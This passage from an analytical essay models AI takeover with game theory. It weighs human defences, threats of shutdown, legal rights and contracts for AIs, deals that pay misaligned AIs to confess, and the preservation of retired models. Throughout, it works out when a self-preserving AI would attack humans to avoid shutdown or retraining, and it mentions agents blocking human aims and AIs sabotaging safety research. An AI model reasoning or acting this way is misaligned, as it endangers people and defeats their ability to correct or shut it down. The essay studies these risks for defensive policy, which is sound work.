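| Capacity to resist | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected deaths if 30% of survivors die later | Expected deaths if all survivors die later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 25% | 55% |
| Middling | 50% | 26% | 32% |
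| High | 10% | 3.5% | 3.7% |

With later deaths included, the difference between low and middling capacity almost disappears. The two are equally deadly when about 34% of survivors die after a takeover, and if more die, the middling level is safer. Someone who shares Soares's pessimism about life under a misaligned AI should therefore want more capacity to resist at every step, even though it makes the attack itself deadlier. The middling level is more of a worry for someone who expects the AI to treat survivors well.

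Humanity's capacity to resist will change as AIs grow stronger. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. That would put people at the high level for now, although Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. If AI abilities grow faster than human defences, human capacity will fall from high to middling and then to low. It would be safer to strengthen defences before that happens, since a population already at the low level would have to pass through the middling one to regain high capacity.

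## Can promises to the AI make human threats less provocative?

People who can hurt an AI also have to convince it that they will leave it alone if it behaves. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, Schelling points out that a threat is meant to give someone a choice. "One more step and I shoot" deters only because it implies that the speaker won't shoot if the other person stops. Schelling sometimes tried to control a child with vague threats of anger, but another child would ruin the effect by observing that "Daddy's mad already."

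An AI that expects its owner to replace it next month, however well it behaves, is in much the same position. A threat of shutdown gives it no reason to hold back and a reason to attack first.

States also often fail to make promises of restraint believable. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), finds that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time. Pauly argues that targets often refuse because they expect punishment even if they comply, and that this is hard to fix because making a threat more believable makes the promise of restraint less so.

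In the earlier example of a dead man's switch, an attack was worth 16 to the AI after accounting for retaliation. Life under human control was worth 20, but a 30% chance of shutdown reduced the value of peace to 14, so the AI attacked. People could make peace worth more than an attack without strengthening retaliation. If they could convince the AI that the chance of shutdown was only 10%, peace would be worth 18 and the AI would wait. They could also leave the chance at 30% and make life under human control worth 25, which would raise the value of peace to 17.5.

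### Why a right not to be harmed does little

The most obvious promise is a law that forbids owners from deleting or retraining an AI without good reason. Salib and Goldstein test such a law in a version of their conflict game. The owner can still exploit the AI by making it work full-time, or deprive it of computing power by giving nearly all its computers to a newer system. The AI's payoff is listed first.

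| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans exploit the AI, it gets 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, so it obeys. Humans get 3500 from exploiting an obedient AI and 3000 from ignoring it, so they exploit it. Nobody attacks, which is an improvement on the original game.

But this peace depends on treating the AI badly. If humans became kinder and let it pursue its own goals, it could get 5000 by attacking them. The peace also depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided human attack had been worth 3999 at the start instead of 5000, humans would have to give up more than 1000 of that to keep the AI obedient, leaving them with less than the 3000 they get from ignoring it.

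The AI also has reason to doubt that the law will last. Everything it gains from the law is a loss to humans, who may repeal the law when their losses grow large. An AI that expects repeal is back in the original game, where it does best by attacking.

### How trade gives the AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, as companies can. A contract in which both sides promised not to fight would be useless, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Both sides can expect to gain from such a trade if a court enforces it, but without a court each does better by cheating, so neither bothers to start.

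The AI would need two other rights to make its contracts worth having. If it had no property rights, its owner could confiscate the computing time it had earned. If it had no right to sue for damage, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5000 it could have got by attacking. The game then looks like this:

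| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5000 | over 5000, over 5000 |

Each side now does better by trading if it expects the other to trade. But an AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking, so mistrust can still cause a war. To see how much mistrust it takes, let $T$ be the value of the whole series of trades and $q$ the AI's estimate of the chance that humans will attack. The AI attacks when

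$$1000q + 5000(1-q) > T(1-q).$$

If $T$ is barely above 5000, almost any fear of a human attack is enough to make the AI attack. If $T$ is 6000, the AI attacks when $q$ is above 50%, and if $T$ is 10,000, when it is above about 83%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still exploit the AI. Because people would be giving something up, this would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise made under pressure.

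Their calculation weights trades in the distant future the same as trades today. They say that discounting later trades would generally only require more rounds, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each round carries a 0.1% risk that the owner replaces the AI and the trading stops, the AI can expect about 1,000 rounds, worth 3,000 in total, so it does better by attacking. Trading is better for the AI only if the risk is below 0.06% per round.

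Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation also requires a game with no fixed last round. AI companies already plan when to retire their products. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, for example, says that the company will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027. An AI that knew it would stop trading on a certain date would have less to lose as the date approached.

Studies of humans offer some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they may not apply to an AI, which, unlike the people studied, might be able to copy itself and expect to do without the other side's labour.

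Rights would also make ordinary punishment possible. A court can't fine an AI that owns nothing, and further penalties would do little to deter one that already expects deletion. If the AI has savings and customers, a court can take a little from it for a small offence and a lot for a serious one.

All this assumes that people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs became better than people at every job. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300. Likewise, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could put its chips to more valuable uses. An AI short of energy would not pay them, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people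 starve.

### Paying an AI to reveal its misalignment

Developers could make smaller promises without waiting for new laws. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes paying misaligned AIs to demonstrate their misalignment, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. The offer is mainly for AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect a more capable successor to replace it, and the successor may not share its goals.

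The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, so the AI would not have to rely on the developer alone. The trustees would keep most of the money invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

The offer suits weak AIs because a small payment can be worth more to them than a slim chance of victory. Suppose an AI values victory at 100 and thinks there is a 50% chance that people will pay. If its chance of victory is 1%, any payment worth more than 2 is better than trying to take over. If its chance is 30%, the payment has to be worth more than 60.

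*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests reducing the amount humans must offer by training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. If an AI's satisfaction grew with the square root of its resources, for example, it would prefer a guaranteed 10% of the world's resources to a 30% chance of getting all of them. Developers would have to make an AI cautious even though they had failed to give it the right goals, but caution may be easier to teach.

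A promise is harder to make believable to an AI that confesses than to one that only refrains from attacking. Schelling notes that when a threat is meant to keep an opponent where he is, every day without shooting confirms the promise not to shoot if he complies. When it is meant to make him move back a mile, he cannot know that a demand for a second mile won't follow. An AI that confesses likewise gives up its secret first, and its developers could then retrain it and pay it nothing.

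A long record of keeping promises would help, but researchers often deceive AIs to test them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AIs are very vulnerable to deception because humans control them. An AI offered a deal may reasonably suspect another test.

In 2026, dealmaking with AIs was still mostly a topic for conference dinners and online comments, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*. The article describes an experiment by Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering money had no more effect on its behaviour than letting it take its objections to Fish. The experiment is therefore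 better evidence that an AI will use a channel for complaints than that anyone can buy its cooperation.

Payment could also backfire, because an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming might scheme in order to sell the evidence. Salib doubts that confessing would be worthwhile for the AI, because its developers would probably modify it or keep it out of use. Lukas Finnveden and two colleagues have proposed that companies attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests.

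### Promises to preserve retired models

Developers have gone further with promises about retirement. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

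Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company still says it hopes to make past models publicly available again, but it has not promised to. That matters to an AI with goals in the outside world, because a stored copy can't advance those goals unless somebody runs it.

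Promising to preserve an AI could still make shutdown less threatening. In the experiments described earlier, agents blocked what humans wanted half as often when they faced a restricted mode instead of deletion. But Schelling's argument suggests that the promise should depend on how the AI behaves. In the dead man's switch example, an AI that attacks keeps its winnings only 16% of the time. Suppose being preserved is worth 10 to it. If people preserve only peaceful AIs, the value of staying peaceful rises from 14 to 17, which is more than the 16 it expects from attacking, so the AI waits. If people also preserve AIs that attack and lose, the value of attacking rises to 24.4, and the AI attacks.

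Anthropic's commitment covers all publicly released models. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the models' welfare, but it gives them less reason to behave than a conditional promise would.

### Could anyone enforce a deal with a superintelligence?

In the comments on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, Thane Ruthenis argues that people without enhanced abilities cannot make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they can neither verify nor enforce it, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful.

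Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book. They compare the problem to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car is more than 80% likely to work, and the salesman's word doesn't help the buyer judge that. An honest AI would have the same trouble proving its honesty. Computer programs can solve the problem by reading each other's code and cooperating only if they can prove that the other will cooperate. People cannot read an AI's mind well enough to do this.

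Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their promises. But they doubt that such a promise would bind the stronger system the AI later became, just as most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four.

Thompson (2025) replies that a superintelligence that wants wealth might restrain itself without any sense of honour. If people can flee to a rival AI, each AI has a reason to treat them well. If a single AI rules everyone, it can gain more by taking a share of what they produce over many years than by ruining them. Even an AI with no long-term interest in people might pay them, because they could otherwise withhold whatever it wanted next. This is a good answer only while human work is worth more to the AI than the resources people use, so it fails once robots can do the work with fewer resources.

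The enforceability objection applies most strongly to high-power AIs. With a low-power AI, people can check each piece of work and stop paying if it cheats, so the AI has more reason to worry about being cheated than people do. With a moderate-power AI, courts can still enforce small contracts, but nobody can enforce its promise to stay peaceful after it becomes much stronger.

### Wealth and growing power

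An AI that earns money could use it to prepare an attack. Salib and Goldstein think the danger is greatest from moderate-power AIs, because weaker ones could not buy enough to threaten humanity and stronger ones would not need the money. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private. They would also forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, and would base penalties on how much power an AI gained from an offence, because the offence might not yet have caused any other harm.

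Their main reply is that a moderate-power AI without rights would attack almost at once, so granting rights could at worst delay the war. This reply depends on that pessimistic assumption. Suppose an attack now would kill 30% of people, while a later attack by a richer AI would kill 90%. If an attack now is certain without rights, granting them saves lives on average as long as the chance of the later attack is below a third. If the chance of an attack now is only 30%, the chance of the later attack must be below 10%.

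An AI's growing strength can also undo a bargain that both sides have kept. Suppose trade is worth 6000 to the AI, but the value of a one-sided attack rises from 5000 to 7000. The AI now does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein hope that trade will become more valuable as AIs improve, which would keep the peace if its value grew fast enough. This problem is also worst for moderate-power AIs, whose position can still change a great deal.

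Power may instead shift away from a low-power AI. Once its owner has replaced it, it cannot make anyone pay what they owe it. An independent foundation helps with this, and so would paying part of the money early.

### Do promises replace the capacity to resist?

Promises to the AI depend on the human capacity to resist. In the bargaining model, an AI will accept less in return for peace when defences make it less likely to win. People who could not resist at all would have to offer it nearly everything, and could not stop it from taking the rest.

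Salib and Goldstein agree that people should keep investing in defence. They say that even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would help keep conflict bad for the AI. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Using it might hurt people much less than AIs, since most everyday computing uses ordinary chips.

But people could also use such a system against a peaceful AI, which brings back Pauly's problem that stronger threats make promises less believable. Promises are easiest to believe when people have little to gain by using their strength first. They can't use air filters to attack an AI, and they would be reluctant to wreck chip factories they profit from. An off-switch is convenient, and people lose little by using it, so it needs the strongest assurances. A law could require owners to get a court's approval before permanently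 shutting down an AI that had harmed nobody, but it would have to let people pause the AI immediately in an emergency.
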